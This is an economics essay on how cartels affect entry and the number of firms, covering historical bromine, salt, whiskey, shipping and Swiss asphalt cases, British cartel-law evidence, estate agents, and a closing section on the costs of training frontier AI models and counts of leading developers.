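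In November 1908 Dow and the German cartel agreed to set prices together worldwide. The Germans left North America. Dow left Europe in return for up to $32,000 a year, depending on the price of bromides, and received a third of sales everywhere else. Levenstein argues that years of selling at low prices had convinced the Germans that Dow really was a low-cost producer, which they had been reluctant to believe. The price rose from 13 to 19 cents at once and reached 39 cents in 1913, although Dow's methods had lowered the industry's costs.

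Dow then made sure that the older American producers could not recover. Three large distributors signed ten-year contracts that barred them from buying those producers' bromine. Dow kept the price at 19 cents for a year and a half, too low for the older firms to make a profit. It also arranged with Mallinckrodt to have the industry's purity standard raised beyond what they could achieve. In 1910 all but one agreed to sell their whole output to Dow. The industry had 13 firms in 1902, nine in January 1908, when only Dow was producing, and seven in 1910. Entry reduced the number of firms because Dow was so much more efficient than the existing producers.

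Salt is a useful comparison because many of the same firms made it, in the same places and from the same brine. They could not hold up the price of salt, which anyone could sell, but for years they held up the price of bromine, which needed a trusted distributor. It also helped that only a few areas had brine with enough bromine in it and that the industry had only 10 to 15 producers. Much of the evidence comes from Dow's correspondence, which explains Dow's reasons more fully than its rivals'.

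### Road building, where the cartel controlled the asphalt

From January 1999 to March 2005, a cartel of road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino divided almost every road contract there among its members. Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026) studied the cartel's written agreement and its bids in *Swimming in Dark Water*. All but one of the canton's 17 road builders belonged to the cartel. Imhof and colleagues assume the firm that stayed out was small because it does not appear in the bidding records. Members had to attend weekly meetings, where they decided who would win each public contract and each private one worth more than 20,000 Swiss francs. The other bidders then submitted higher prices to make the competition look real.

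Asphalt has to be laid hot, within about an hour and a half of leaving the mixing plant. This limits a plant's reach to roughly 50 to 80 kilometres, and Ticino's borders and terrain isolate it further. Ten of the road builders jointly owned the largest plant, which supplied 50 to 60% of the canton's asphalt. Two others owned a plant that supplied 10 to 20%, so the twelve firms together controlled between 60 and 80% of the supply.

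The agreement barred members from selling asphalt or other essential materials to outsiders. A newcomer would therefore probably have had to build a mixing plant, which Imhof and colleagues consider expensive enough to deter entry. Control of these materials also kept members from cheating, because a firm that broke the agreement risked losing its own supply. In the earlier theoretical models, cheating and entry are separate problems that often call for different responses, but this cartel dealt with both through one rule, without payments between members.

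Imhof and colleagues estimate that the cartel raised prices by at least 45%. A simpler comparison, of the lowest bids with the official engineers' estimates, gives a similar result. The bids were close to or above the estimates while the cartel lasted and about 30 percentage points below them after it collapsed. A fall from 100% to 70% of the estimate implies that the old price was 43% too high.

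Those figures give a rough estimate of what an entrant could have gained. The public contracts in the data were worth 248 million francs in the cartel years. An overcharge of 45% accounts for about 77 million of that, or 12 million a year. An eighteenth firm with an equal share would have received about 0.7 million francs a year in extra profit. It could have counted on that money only while collusion lasted, but a mixing plant would have lasted much longer. The barrier was effective partly because the market was small. In a region with ten times as much road building, the same plant might have been a good investment.

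Imhof and colleagues do not report any attempt to enter, so they infer from the cost of getting around the ban that it deterred outsiders. Seventeen firms bid during the cartel and 16 in the following year, when prices were much lower. This fits with the plants having kept newcomers out, but also with nobody having wanted to enter. The three-page agreement is stronger evidence, because the members thought the ban worth including.

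### Help from governments

Governments helped several of these cartels, with mixed results. Michigan's salt producers drafted the state's first inspection law, and state inspectors reported each plant's output daily, which helped pool members watch one another. But the inspectors had no authority outside Michigan, and much of the new salt came from elsewhere. Germany's bromine cartel was a sister of the potash cartel, which the state actively supported, and German state governments owned several bromine producers.

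A very high tariff kept foreign spirits out of the United States, but Troesken's evidence suggests that the federal tax on spirits encouraged competition from illegal stills. When the tax rose by 20 cents a gallon in August 1894, the price before tax fell from 27 cents to 14. Legal distillers apparently could not pass the increase on to their customers, because illegal producers did not pay it. Federal agents seized 456 stills in 1887 and 1,016 in 1894, though stricter enforcement could also explain the rise.

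A tariff can also help firms entering against a foreign cartel. British producers supplied all the bleach sold in the United States until 1897, when Dow and another American company entered the market. Congress imposed a duty of about 10% on imported bleach that year. Dow had been preparing to enter for at least four years, and Levenstein found no sign that it had expected the tariff, but the tariff must have made survival easier.

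### Sunk costs, inputs and the entrant's money

The table compares the five cases on what an entrant had to spend, what the cartel controlled and how much money the entrants had.

| Industry | What an entrant had to pay for | What the cartel controlled | Entrants' finances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | A simple salt works | Nothing that entrants needed | Modest funds were enough | Pools failed within a year or two |
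| Spirits | A distillery | Wholesalers, as long as it paid them | Established dealers, and sellers with the trust's money | Trust in receivership by 1895 |
| Shipping | Mostly early losses | The established routes | Varied widely | Price wars against weaker lines, admission for some entrants |
| Bromine | A plant and years of experiments | The two main distributors | Weak in 1894, strong by 1902 | Agreements in 1894, 1902 and 1908 |
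| Road building | Probably an asphalt plant | 60 to 80% of the asphalt | No recorded entrant | Little change in the number of firms |

A higher sunk cost did not always mean less entry. The older bromine producers had average assets of only about $50,000, yet a newcomer whose costs were half theirs was nearly ruined because it lacked a distributor. Bleach required far more money, and three of the American entrants had capital of between $1.7 million and $5 million. Even so, four American companies and a subsidiary of the British producer built bleach plants within about a decade. The bleach producers fixed prices for a while, until the newer entrants made formal collusion impossible. American sales of bleach were about 14 times those of bromine in 1890, so the bleach market could repay a bigger investment.

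Control of an input or a sales channel protected a cartel only while entrants could not get around it. Whiskey wholesalers could build distilleries, so paying them to be loyal gave the trust little lasting protection. Bromine's two distributors were harder to replace, but they had left out Rosengarten, which gave Dow another outlet once its product was good enough. The asphalt owners were better protected because outsiders could not bring in asphalt from far away, and members without plants had no reason to risk losing their supply.

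An entrant's finances affected how the incumbents treated it and how long it could hold out. British shipping cartels were more likely to fight poorly financed lines. Dow accepted the bromine distributors' terms when it was close to failure, and rejected them eight years later when it could afford a price war. The whiskey trust faced dealers who could pay for their own distilleries, and the trust ran short of money first.

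Two of these cartels also gave their rivals money. The whiskey trust bought distilleries, and some of the sellers built new ones. The bromine distributors let Midland share in the high price, and Midland spent part of the profit on the plant and research that later allowed Dow to leave. Refusing to admit Midland might also have hurt the distributors, since Midland was already offering bromides at 60% of the market price and could in time have found buyers. But a cartel that pays an entrant to cooperate may face a stronger competitor when the agreement expires, especially if the entrant has lower costs.

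## What changes in the rules did to the number of firms

Histories of single cartels record who entered, but not how many firms the industry would have had without collusion. A law that ends collusion in some industries but not others, as a British Act of 1956 did, gives better evidence because the two groups can be compared. American estate agents allow a different comparison, because they charge nearly the same percentage in every city while house prices vary enormously. Container shipping lost its cartels on all the main routes within a few years, which left no unaffected route to compare, so the best evidence comes from a simulation. In all three cases, high prices seem to have drawn in firms or ships that competition would not have supported.

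### Britain's register of agreements

In the mid-1950s, nearly half of British manufacturing was subject to price-fixing agreements. These were legal, though courts would not enforce them, and trade associations ran most of them. The Restrictive Trade Practices Act of 1956 required firms to register any such agreement, even an unwritten one. They then had to abandon it unless an official cleared it as unimportant or they persuaded a new Restrictive Practices Court that its benefits outweighed the harm.

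Nobody knew how strict the court would be, so most industries registered their agreements instead of dropping or hiding them. Firms had registered 2,240 agreements by the end of 1959, according to a review of George Symeonidis's book *The Effects of Competition* (2003). The court struck down the first agreements it heard that year, and most industries then dropped their own without a hearing.

The register gave economists a list of colluding industries that did not depend on which cartels prosecutors had caught, but it leaves out cartels that entrants destroyed before 1956.

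Symeonidis (2024), in *Unprofitable Cartels*, compared 38 industries that had colluded with 55 that had not. He counted an industry as collusive if products under significant restrictions made up more than half of its sales, and as competitive if they made up less than a fifth. Between 1954 and 1958, before any agreement ended, the average number of firms fell by 13% in the collusive industries and 14% in the competitive ones. The table shows what happened next. It covers only firms with at least 25 employees and industries with data for all four years.

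| Year | Firms per industry, had colluded | Change since 1958 | Firms per industry, had not colluded | Change since 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 198 | | 169 | |
| 1963 | 164 | −17% | 151 | −10% |
| 1968 | 140 | −29% | 141 | −16% |
| 1973 | 133 | −33% | 152 | −10% |

The two groups also differed in ways other than the law. When Symeonidis compares them without adjusting for this, his estimate implies that ending collusion had reduced the number of firms by about 23% by 1973. When he allows for sales, capital per worker, imports, advertising and research, the reduction is about 13%. He summarises the effect as 15 to 20%.

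The effect took more than a decade to appear in full, and the estimates for 1963 are too small to distinguish from zero. Many industries had replaced their price agreements with agreements to exchange information about prices, which worked almost as well. The court ruled against the information agreements in the mid-1960s, and price wars followed in several industries.

Unlike the number of firms, the average firm's profit and the industry's profit margin did not change significantly more in the colluding industries than in the others. The economist Reinhard Selten had predicted this in 1984. Under free entry, colluding firms have no surplus to absorb a fall in price. When collusion ends, some close or merge until the survivors' profits recover, so the lasting effect is fewer firms.

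The fall was much smaller than in the simple models. In the earlier example of firms that choose quantities, collusion supports 20 firms and competition only seven. One likely reason for the smaller fall is semicollusion, since the British agreements fixed prices but generally did not limit capacity, advertising or research. Owners may also keep plants they cannot resell running for years after such plants have stopped being worth building.

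The estimates fit the theory more closely on market size. They imply that an industry whose sales quadruple ends up with about 1.9 times as many firms, close to the doubling that the theory predicts when firms compete by choosing quantities.

### When the cartel had kept others out

Free entry explains the British results only if the cartels let newcomers in, and most apparently did. The Monopolies Commission investigated 14 colluding industries in the 1950s, which had some of the most restrictive agreements in the country, and found evidence of restricted membership in only four. Associations sometimes rejected applicants, but they normally admitted a powerful outsider rather than compete with it. The agreements were also fairly strong, since the cartel held at least 90% of the market in about two-thirds of 40 cases in one set of studies.

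Where a cartel had kept newcomers out, its members should have been earning more than they needed to survive, so ending the cartel should have reduced their profits without driving many of them out. Symeonidis tested this by comparing changes in profit margins with changes in the number of firms. His estimates imply that a colluding industry that lost no firms ended up with a margin about 3.3 percentage points lower than one that lost 40% of its firms, a large difference given that the average margin was about 18% of sales. He found no such link among industries that had never colluded.

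A ban on collusion can even increase the number of firms, as it did in car batteries and wallpaper. Battery makers had refused to supply any buyer that also dealt with outsiders. After they stopped, the number of producers rose from 11 in 1963 to 16 in 1968, then fell back to 11 by 1973. The wallpaper cartel had rewarded distributors for buying only from its members. The chemical company ICI entered in the early 1960s and several other firms followed, although sales were growing slowly. The number of producers rose from 12 in 1968 to 15 by the mid-1970s. The market leader's share fell from 79% to 52%, and industry profit margins fell from about 25% to 20%.

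The link between margins and firm numbers may also have arisen because firms that had lost their agreement merged to regain control over the price, and those that merged most kept the highest margins. This pattern would also appear only in industries that had once colluded. Free entry is the better explanation, because most cartels had open membership and the Monopolies Commission usually described their profits as reasonable, but some mergers could have served both purposes.

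### Concentration, advertising and research

An earlier paper, Symeonidis's *Price Competition and Market Structure* (1999), measured the effect on concentration, the five largest firms' share of an industry's sales. Between 1958 and 1975 this share rose by 14.7 percentage points in industries that had colluded and by 7.4 points in those that had not. The table gives his estimates of how much the end of collusion added, after allowing for market size and the cost of a plant. Some industries are in both the advertising-heavy and research-heavy groups.

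| Type of industry | Industries that had colluded | Added by 1963 | Added by 1968 | Added by 1975–77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little advertising or research | 38 | 3.9 points | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Advertising above 1% of sales | 10 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| Advertising above 2% of sales | 5 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| Research above 1% of sales | 10 | −0.9 | 7.5 | 9.8 |

By the mid-1970s the effect on the number of firms was statistically significant at the 5% level in every group of industries. It was nearly complete by 1968 in industries with little advertising or research. It came later in research-intensive industries, partly because two of them kept their agreements until after 1963 and price competition did not fully emerge in two others until after 1968.

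In theory, tougher price competition need not raise concentration in industries that spend heavily on advertising or research, because firms there might cut that spending enough to survive. In Britain, concentration rose in these industries too. The larger estimates in the last two rows are weak evidence that the effect was stronger there, since they rest on five and ten industries.

Symeonidis found that a growing market lowered concentration in industries with little advertising or research. There was no such effect where firms spent more than 2% of sales on advertising, or where they spent more than 1% on research and little on advertising. This supports Sutton's argument about endogenous sunk costs.

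A comparison of industries in a single year would have missed the effect of collusion. In 1958 the five largest firms had 58.5% of sales in the colluding industries and 54.2% in the others. The colluding industries used more capital, which raises concentration and also makes collusion more likely, so the difference could be mistaken for a sign that collusion leads to slightly fewer firms. Levenstein and Suslow mention that high prices can have the opposite effect, reducing concentration by keeping less efficient firms in business. The two influences appear to have roughly cancelled out until the law removed the second.

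Earlier British studies had reached mixed conclusions. A 1977 study found a larger rise in concentration where agreements had ended, but the markets in its comparison group were growing faster. A 1979 study found no difference in merger activity, but it covered only about 30 industries. The two papers by Symeonidis deserve more weight because they use much larger samples and allow for market growth.

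The United States may have had a similar experience after the Sherman Act of 1890 banned agreements in restraint of trade. American firms merged in huge numbers between 1898 and 1902, and merging let former cartel members set one price without an agreement. But changes in corporation law and the growth of the stock market were also making mergers easier, and economists have struggled to separate the causes. Britain had other reasons for mergers in the 1960s too, including tax changes, but the same changes applied to industries that had never colluded, so the two groups can be compared.

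### Estate agents, where the fee follows the price of the house

American estate agents have typically charged 6% of the sale price, whatever the house costs. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare describe the market as apparently cartelized, although the rate is not completely uniform. An agent earns twice as much for selling a $400,000 house as for a $200,000 one, though the work may be nearly the same. It costs little to become an agent, so higher fees should attract more of them.

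Suppose 10,000 houses are sold each year in each of two cities, at $200,000 each in one and $400,000 in the other. At a 6% commission, sellers pay $120 million in the cheaper city and $240 million in the more expensive one. If people keep becoming agents until each earns $60,000, the cheaper city will have 2,000 agents selling five houses a year each, and the more expensive one will have 4,000 selling two and a half. Sellers in the more expensive city pay twice as much commission, but agents there earn the same as in the cheaper city.

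Hsieh and Moretti (2003) found something similar when they compared American cities in *Can Free Entry Be Inefficient?*. Where property is more expensive, a larger share of workers are estate agents, each agent sells fewer houses per hour worked, and the typical agent's real wage is the same. The extra commission pays for more agents, who spend more of their time competing for clients. That time uses up the monopoly profit, as set-up costs do in the simple model of free entry.

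The main objection is that agents in expensive cities may provide a better service, which would make the additional agents worth their cost. Hsieh and Moretti could not rule this out completely, but they found that buyers in expensive cities spend only slightly longer searching and that houses there sell faster. The faster sales could mean either that the houses are easier to sell or that the agents are working harder to sell them.

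Barwick and Pathak's study of Greater Boston, *The Costs of Free Entry* (2015), weakens the objection. They found that the entry of real estate agents between 1998 and 2007 lowered the average quality of service. They attributed 24% of entry to the rise in house prices in the early 2000s, and estimated that this rise reduced the number of houses each agent sold by 31%.

Barwick and Pathak also simulated halving the commission rate. About 40% of agents would leave, those who remained would sell 73% more houses each, and consumers would gain about $2 billion. If all agents needed the same income to stay in business, half would leave. Fewer leave in the simulation because the remaining agents would accept about 14% less in commission, evidently because some people have fewer alternatives than others.

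In 2024 the National Association of Realtors, the agents' main trade body, settled a group of lawsuits by agreeing to bar offers of payment to buyers' agents from the shared property listings. The settlement does not set a commission rate, so it tests the theory only where rates fall. The number of agents also depends on how many houses are sold, so a fall in the number of agents after 2024 would not by itself show that lower commissions had driven them out. A better test would compare cities where commissions fell a lot with cities where they barely changed.

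### Container shipping with and without its cartels

For more than a century, many governments allowed shipping lines on the same route to form cartels called conferences, which set common freight rates and shared out the cargo. Lines outside the conference could still serve the route. In early 1980 a large American line, Sea-Land, began leaving Pacific conferences to set its own rates. The US Shipping Act of 1984 then required conferences on American routes to let any member set its own rates. Freight rates were about 32% lower in 1980–1983 than in 1974–1979, and fell about another 25% after that, allowing for oil prices and economic growth.

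Some of this fall could have come from lower operating costs or weaker demand. *Industry Dynamics with Cartels* (Otani, 2023) separates these causes with a model of the industry that covers the Pacific, Atlantic and Asia–Europe routes and works in three steps.

Otani first estimates how demand responds to price and how the cost of carrying a container rises as ships fill up. He treats the years from 1984 as competitive and assumes that the price in those years equalled the cost of carrying one more container. He attributes to the cartel any part of the higher price before 1984 that is not due to costs. He estimates this effect at $1,807 per standard container in 1973–1979 and $998 in 1980–1983, or between 30% and 70% of the average freight rate.

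Otani then infers the cost of entering and expanding from the lines' decisions. Each year a line in the model can leave, carry on or build enough ships to move up to the next of four size classes, and outsiders can enter. If few lines entered when profits were high, entry must have been expensive. Otani estimates that entry cost $2.9 billion to $4.2 billion and moving up a class cost $3.3 billion to $9.8 billion. These estimates depend on an assumption about how much chance influences a line's decisions.

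Finally, he removes the cartel's effect on the price from 1973 onward and simulates each market 1,000 times, letting the lines make new decisions about entry and shipbuilding. The table shows the average number of large lines in 1984. The last three columns, calculated from his results, give totals for 1973–1983 in billions of dollars, discounted to 1973.

| Market | Second-largest size class, with cartel → without | Largest class, with cartel → without | Customers' gain without cartel | Lines' lost profit, before fixed costs | Fixed costs saved |
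|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 5.76 → 5.07 | Not available in the model | 4.8 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Atlantic | 2.70 → 3.25 | 0.66 → 0.27 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Asia–Europe | 2.97 → 2.55 | 1.61 → 1.41 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 8.7 |

Without the cartel, lower profits reduce spending on entry and shipbuilding by 12 to 23%, and total capacity is smaller. In the Atlantic market, some lines that would have reached the largest class remain one class below it. Smaller fleets have to run fuller, which raises the cost of each container and cancels part of the price cut. Customers' benefit rises by only 2 to 4%, partly because of how the model measures it. With demand as unresponsive as Otani estimates, customers' benefit in the model is about nine times what they paid, so even a large price cut raises it by only a small percentage.

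Most of the benefit of ending the cartel comes from shipping lines spending less on ships and services. Across the three markets, customers gain about $14 billion, lines lose about $12 billion in profit, and the industry saves about $21 billion in the costs of entry, shipbuilding and operation. But these estimates stop in 1983, and ships built under the cartel would have kept carrying cargo after that. Including the value of that later use would reduce the benefit and could turn it into a loss.

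The cartel's method of sharing cargo also mattered. Otani assumes that each member's quota was proportional to its capacity, which rewards adding capacity, as in the German coal cartel. In the Atlantic market, shifting the quotas towards large lines raises the average number of lines in the largest class from 0.66 to 0.94 and the cost of entry and shipbuilding by 26%. A similar shift towards small lines lowers the average to 0.19 and the cost by 19%. In the other two markets, a strong shift towards large lines reduces total spending because it discourages small lines from entering or staying.

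Otani had no data on the prices of lines outside the conferences, so the simulation holds their traffic constant. These lines outnumbered conference members in all three markets, by an average of 61 to 14 in the Atlantic between 1966 and 1990. They had probably benefited from the conferences' high prices, so ending the cartel might have driven many of them out. It might also have given them more business if conference members built fewer ships. The simulation therefore shows that ending the cartel reduces investment by its members, but not how many shipping lines there would have been in total.

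### What each study assumes about competition

In all three cases, firms spend much of the extra revenue from collusion on entering or expanding, and they keep less of it than the price suggests. These findings rest on different assumptions about what would have happened without collusion.

The British study uses industries that had never colluded to estimate what would have happened to the others if the law had not changed. It needs no assumption about how tough competition became after 1959, because it measures what followed. Some cartels may have continued in secret, in which case the estimates are too low.

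The comparison of estate agents includes no city where agents compete freely on price. It assumes that a cheap city has roughly as many agents as an expensive one would have with lower fees. The Boston simulation likewise replaces one uniform commission with a smaller one. Real price competition could have different effects, for example if a few large firms won most of the business by offering low fixed fees.

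The shipping model makes the strongest assumption, that without the cartel the price would equal the cost of carrying one more container however few lines remained. The handful of large lines on each route might well have kept the price somewhat higher without any agreement. Profits, entry and shipbuilding would then have fallen by less than in the simulation.

This difference also affects how much customers gain from a ban in the long run. In Britain, some firms left and the survivors could raise their margins again, so the price just after a cartel collapses can be lower than the long-run price. Symeonidis argues that estimates of cartel overcharges are too high if they ignore this. In the shipping model, prices rise when lines leave only because the remaining ships run fuller.

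The British results are the most reliable guide to the number of firms because they come from an actual ban and include a comparison group. They apply best to long-lived legal cartels that admitted newcomers. They are less relevant to secret agreements among a few firms behind high entry barriers, where a ban may lower profits without changing the number of firms.

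## What it costs to build a frontier AI model and how many developers do it

Leading AI developers have no price agreement, so we cannot compare how many there are with and without one, as Symeonidis did for British manufacturers. Following the theory, this section starts instead with the cost of entry, which for AI depends on what a newcomer wants to build. The cost of matching the best current model rises every year, while the cost of reaching any given level of performance, called the fixed-capability cost, falls because developers find better methods and chips improve.

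Developers train a model by running data through it on specialised chips and adjusting it in response. They call the amount of calculation "compute" and measure it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The largest training runs use more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

### The rising cost of the best model

According to *Trends in AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Developers have used more chips, run them for longer and bought better ones. Since 2023 a dollar spent on chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, so the cost of training has risen more slowly than compute, by about 3.5-fold a year.

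Other estimates are lower. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 2.9. It spreads the price of the chips over their working life instead of charging it all to one run. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) finds that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. That is about a doubling each year, whereas growth of 3.5 times a year would have produced a rise of more than sixtyfold.

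The chart includes only training runs with cost estimates, and leading developers disclose little about their newest models, so the most expensive recent runs may be missing. The largest run in Epoch AI's list is Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is about 24 times the estimate for GPT-4, which implies that training compute grew nearly fourfold a year between the two models. The cost of training the best model has risen fast, but the rate since 2025 is uncertain.

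The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold each year. If the largest training run needs five times as much compute every year, the number of such runs that the new chips could support halves each year.

### The falling cost of a given level

Estimates of how fast the fixed-capability cost falls vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The lowest comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and co-authors, which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The paper covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

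Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much a model gains from extra compute and b measures the quality of its methods. Compute and methods improved together, so the difficulty is telling their effects apart. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share the same methods and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

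The result is sensitive to k. The first Llama generation implies that the compute needed falls fivefold a year, the second fourfold, and the third twentyfold. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the third figure but had no strong reason to drop it. When they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

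By their figures, the leading models gained about 0.55 points of capability a year, about 0.3 points of which came from better methods. A developer that kept up with the methods but never enlarged its training runs would fall behind the leaders by about 0.25 points a year, which is between five and six months of progress at the frontier.

The highest estimates are for catching up to capabilities that earlier models have reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it tracks the smallest amount of compute with which any model had reached it. That amount fell by a median factor of 16 per year, or about 60 by a weighted average. The paper forecasts a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that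 the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

A follower, meaning a developer that reaches a level after a leader has, should improve faster than the frontier does. It knows the level can be reached and often has some idea which methods worked. It may also use distillation, which means training its model on a leader's outputs, but Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate.

But the high figures probably exaggerate the savings. Developers have had more time to tune newer models to the benchmarks that rank them. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the cost from training to use. Savings also look larger when the earlier model was trained inefficiently. Epoch AI notes that the final run for DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took 30.8 million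 hours on more powerful chips. At that rate, an elevenfold saving in five months would become more than 300-fold in a year. It is more likely that Llama was trained inefficiently than that methods were improving that fast.

Estimates over longer periods show costs falling more slowly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post sceptical of claims of exponential improvement, cites nanochat, a project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 at a 600th of the cost. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and nanochat from 2025, so the cost fell a little under threefold a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. The author claims no expertise in the subject, and GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, but the comparison covers six years instead of two.

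| What the estimate covers | Fall in compute needed, per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3× | 25 months |
| Most capable models | 6× (range 1–50×) | 15 months |
| Most efficient models | 9× (range 3–40×) | 13 months |
| Catching up, 2023–2025, median | 16× | 10 months |
| Catching up, 2023–2025, weighted average | 60× | 7 months |

### An example in dollars

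The costs in this example are calculated for illustration and are not published estimates. Suppose a leader trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on rented chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) calculates the cost of a run by multiplying the chip-hours it takes by the rental price. The paper's standard chip, Nvidia's H800, can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 25% of that speed, which is typical for training, the run takes 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million at $2 an hour. The speeds and prices that Denain and Wu consider plausible give a range of $120 million to $560 million.

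A follower that wants the same capability a year later benefits from better methods and from chips that do 49% more computation per dollar, but matching the new best model costs 3.5 times what the leader paid for the earlier one.

| Goal | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Same capability, methods improve 3× a year | $50 million | $11 million |
| Same capability, methods improve 6× a year | $25 million | $3 million |
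| Same capability, methods improve 16× a year | $9 million | $400,000 |
| Same capability, methods improve 60× a year | $2.5 million | $28,000 |
| Match the new best model | $790 million | $2.8 billion |

At the middle estimate of sixfold, matching the new best model after two years costs about a thousand times as much as matching the old one. The last figure for catching up, $28,000, is not believable because it is only about a month's pay for a junior researcher at a leading developer. The 60-fold rate describes a short period when followers had a lot to copy, and it cannot continue for long at any one level.

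### What else an entrant must pay for

The final training run accounts for less than half of the cost of developing a model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of it went on the final runs of released models. They made the same calculation for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), which published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

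In the example, those two shares imply that a developer with a $25 million final run spends $110 million to $205 million on research. The developer cannot recover any of that money, because a failed experiment has no resale value.

Followers should need fewer experiments than leaders, so the final training run should be a larger share of their spending. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. The final run's share of MiniMax's spending falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded, though this is a lower bound. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

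Staff are the other large expense. For models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI estimates that hardware made up 47 to 67% of the development cost, research staff 29 to 49%, and energy 2 to 6%. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A developer cannot recover salaries, but employees take what they have learned to their next employer, which lowers that employer's costs. Spending on data is also mostly sunk unless the owner can license the data.

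Computing equipment is by far the biggest expense for a firm that builds its own, but also the easiest to avoid for a newcomer, who can rent instead. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. MiniMax rents all the compute it uses for research, and Z.ai rents most of what it uses. A firm that rents can stop paying when the project ends, unless it has signed a long contract.

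Chips that a firm owns are like the telescope in the OECD's example, which the university could move to another campus. The owner can sell them or rent them out, and there are many possible customers, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. But part of the price is sunk. If new chips offer 49% more performance per dollar each year, a year-old chip should be worth about a third less than its owner paid.

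Some barriers have little to do with money. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports trade figures consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. Chinese companies also make their own chips, but a large Huawei-run site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

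Construction time is another barrier to entry. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and the compute used in the largest training runs grows almost thirtyfold in that time. A data centre planned around today's largest run would therefore be far too small by the time it opened.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. That includes the cost of serving customers, so it is not all a cost of entry. Much of the rest is an endogenous sunk cost, since each leading developer's spending raises the amount its rivals must match. The leaders plan to spend tens to hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure, far more than they earn. Even so, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit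 on compute.

### Counting developers against a fixed level

In mid-2025, Epoch AI published a list of 33 models from 12 developers that were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and it is the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risks". OpenAI has eight of the models, Google six and Anthropic five. Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai have two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia have one each.

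It is not always clear which models exceed the compute threshold. Many developers disclose too little to calculate compute directly, so Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It found another 22 models that probably fall below the threshold but might not.

A list based on compute also leaves out developers that reached the same ability with less of it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, well below the threshold, yet R1 came close to OpenAI's best model on some benchmarks. Also counting developers with a model at least as capable as the original GPT-4 would now add DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Moonshot, another Chinese start-up. The total would then be at least 16, but it would mix a measure of compute with a measure of ability.

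The number of developers is likely to keep growing. By the formula in the dollar example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million. In a single year, MiniMax spent about $32 million on final runs and Z.ai spent about $27 million. Epoch AI projected how many models would pass fixed thresholds and concluded that regulators would have to either deal with many models or keep raising the threshold. A cumulative list also keeps developers that have since given up, so it never gets shorter.

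### Counting developers against the current best

The second way of counting includes developers whose models are within a set distance of the best one available. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It uses a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. By 17 November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the successors to the top two models, held the top two places. Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method on 4 November to estimate uncertainty better, so scores from before and after that date may not be comparable, but the same two companies led under both methods.

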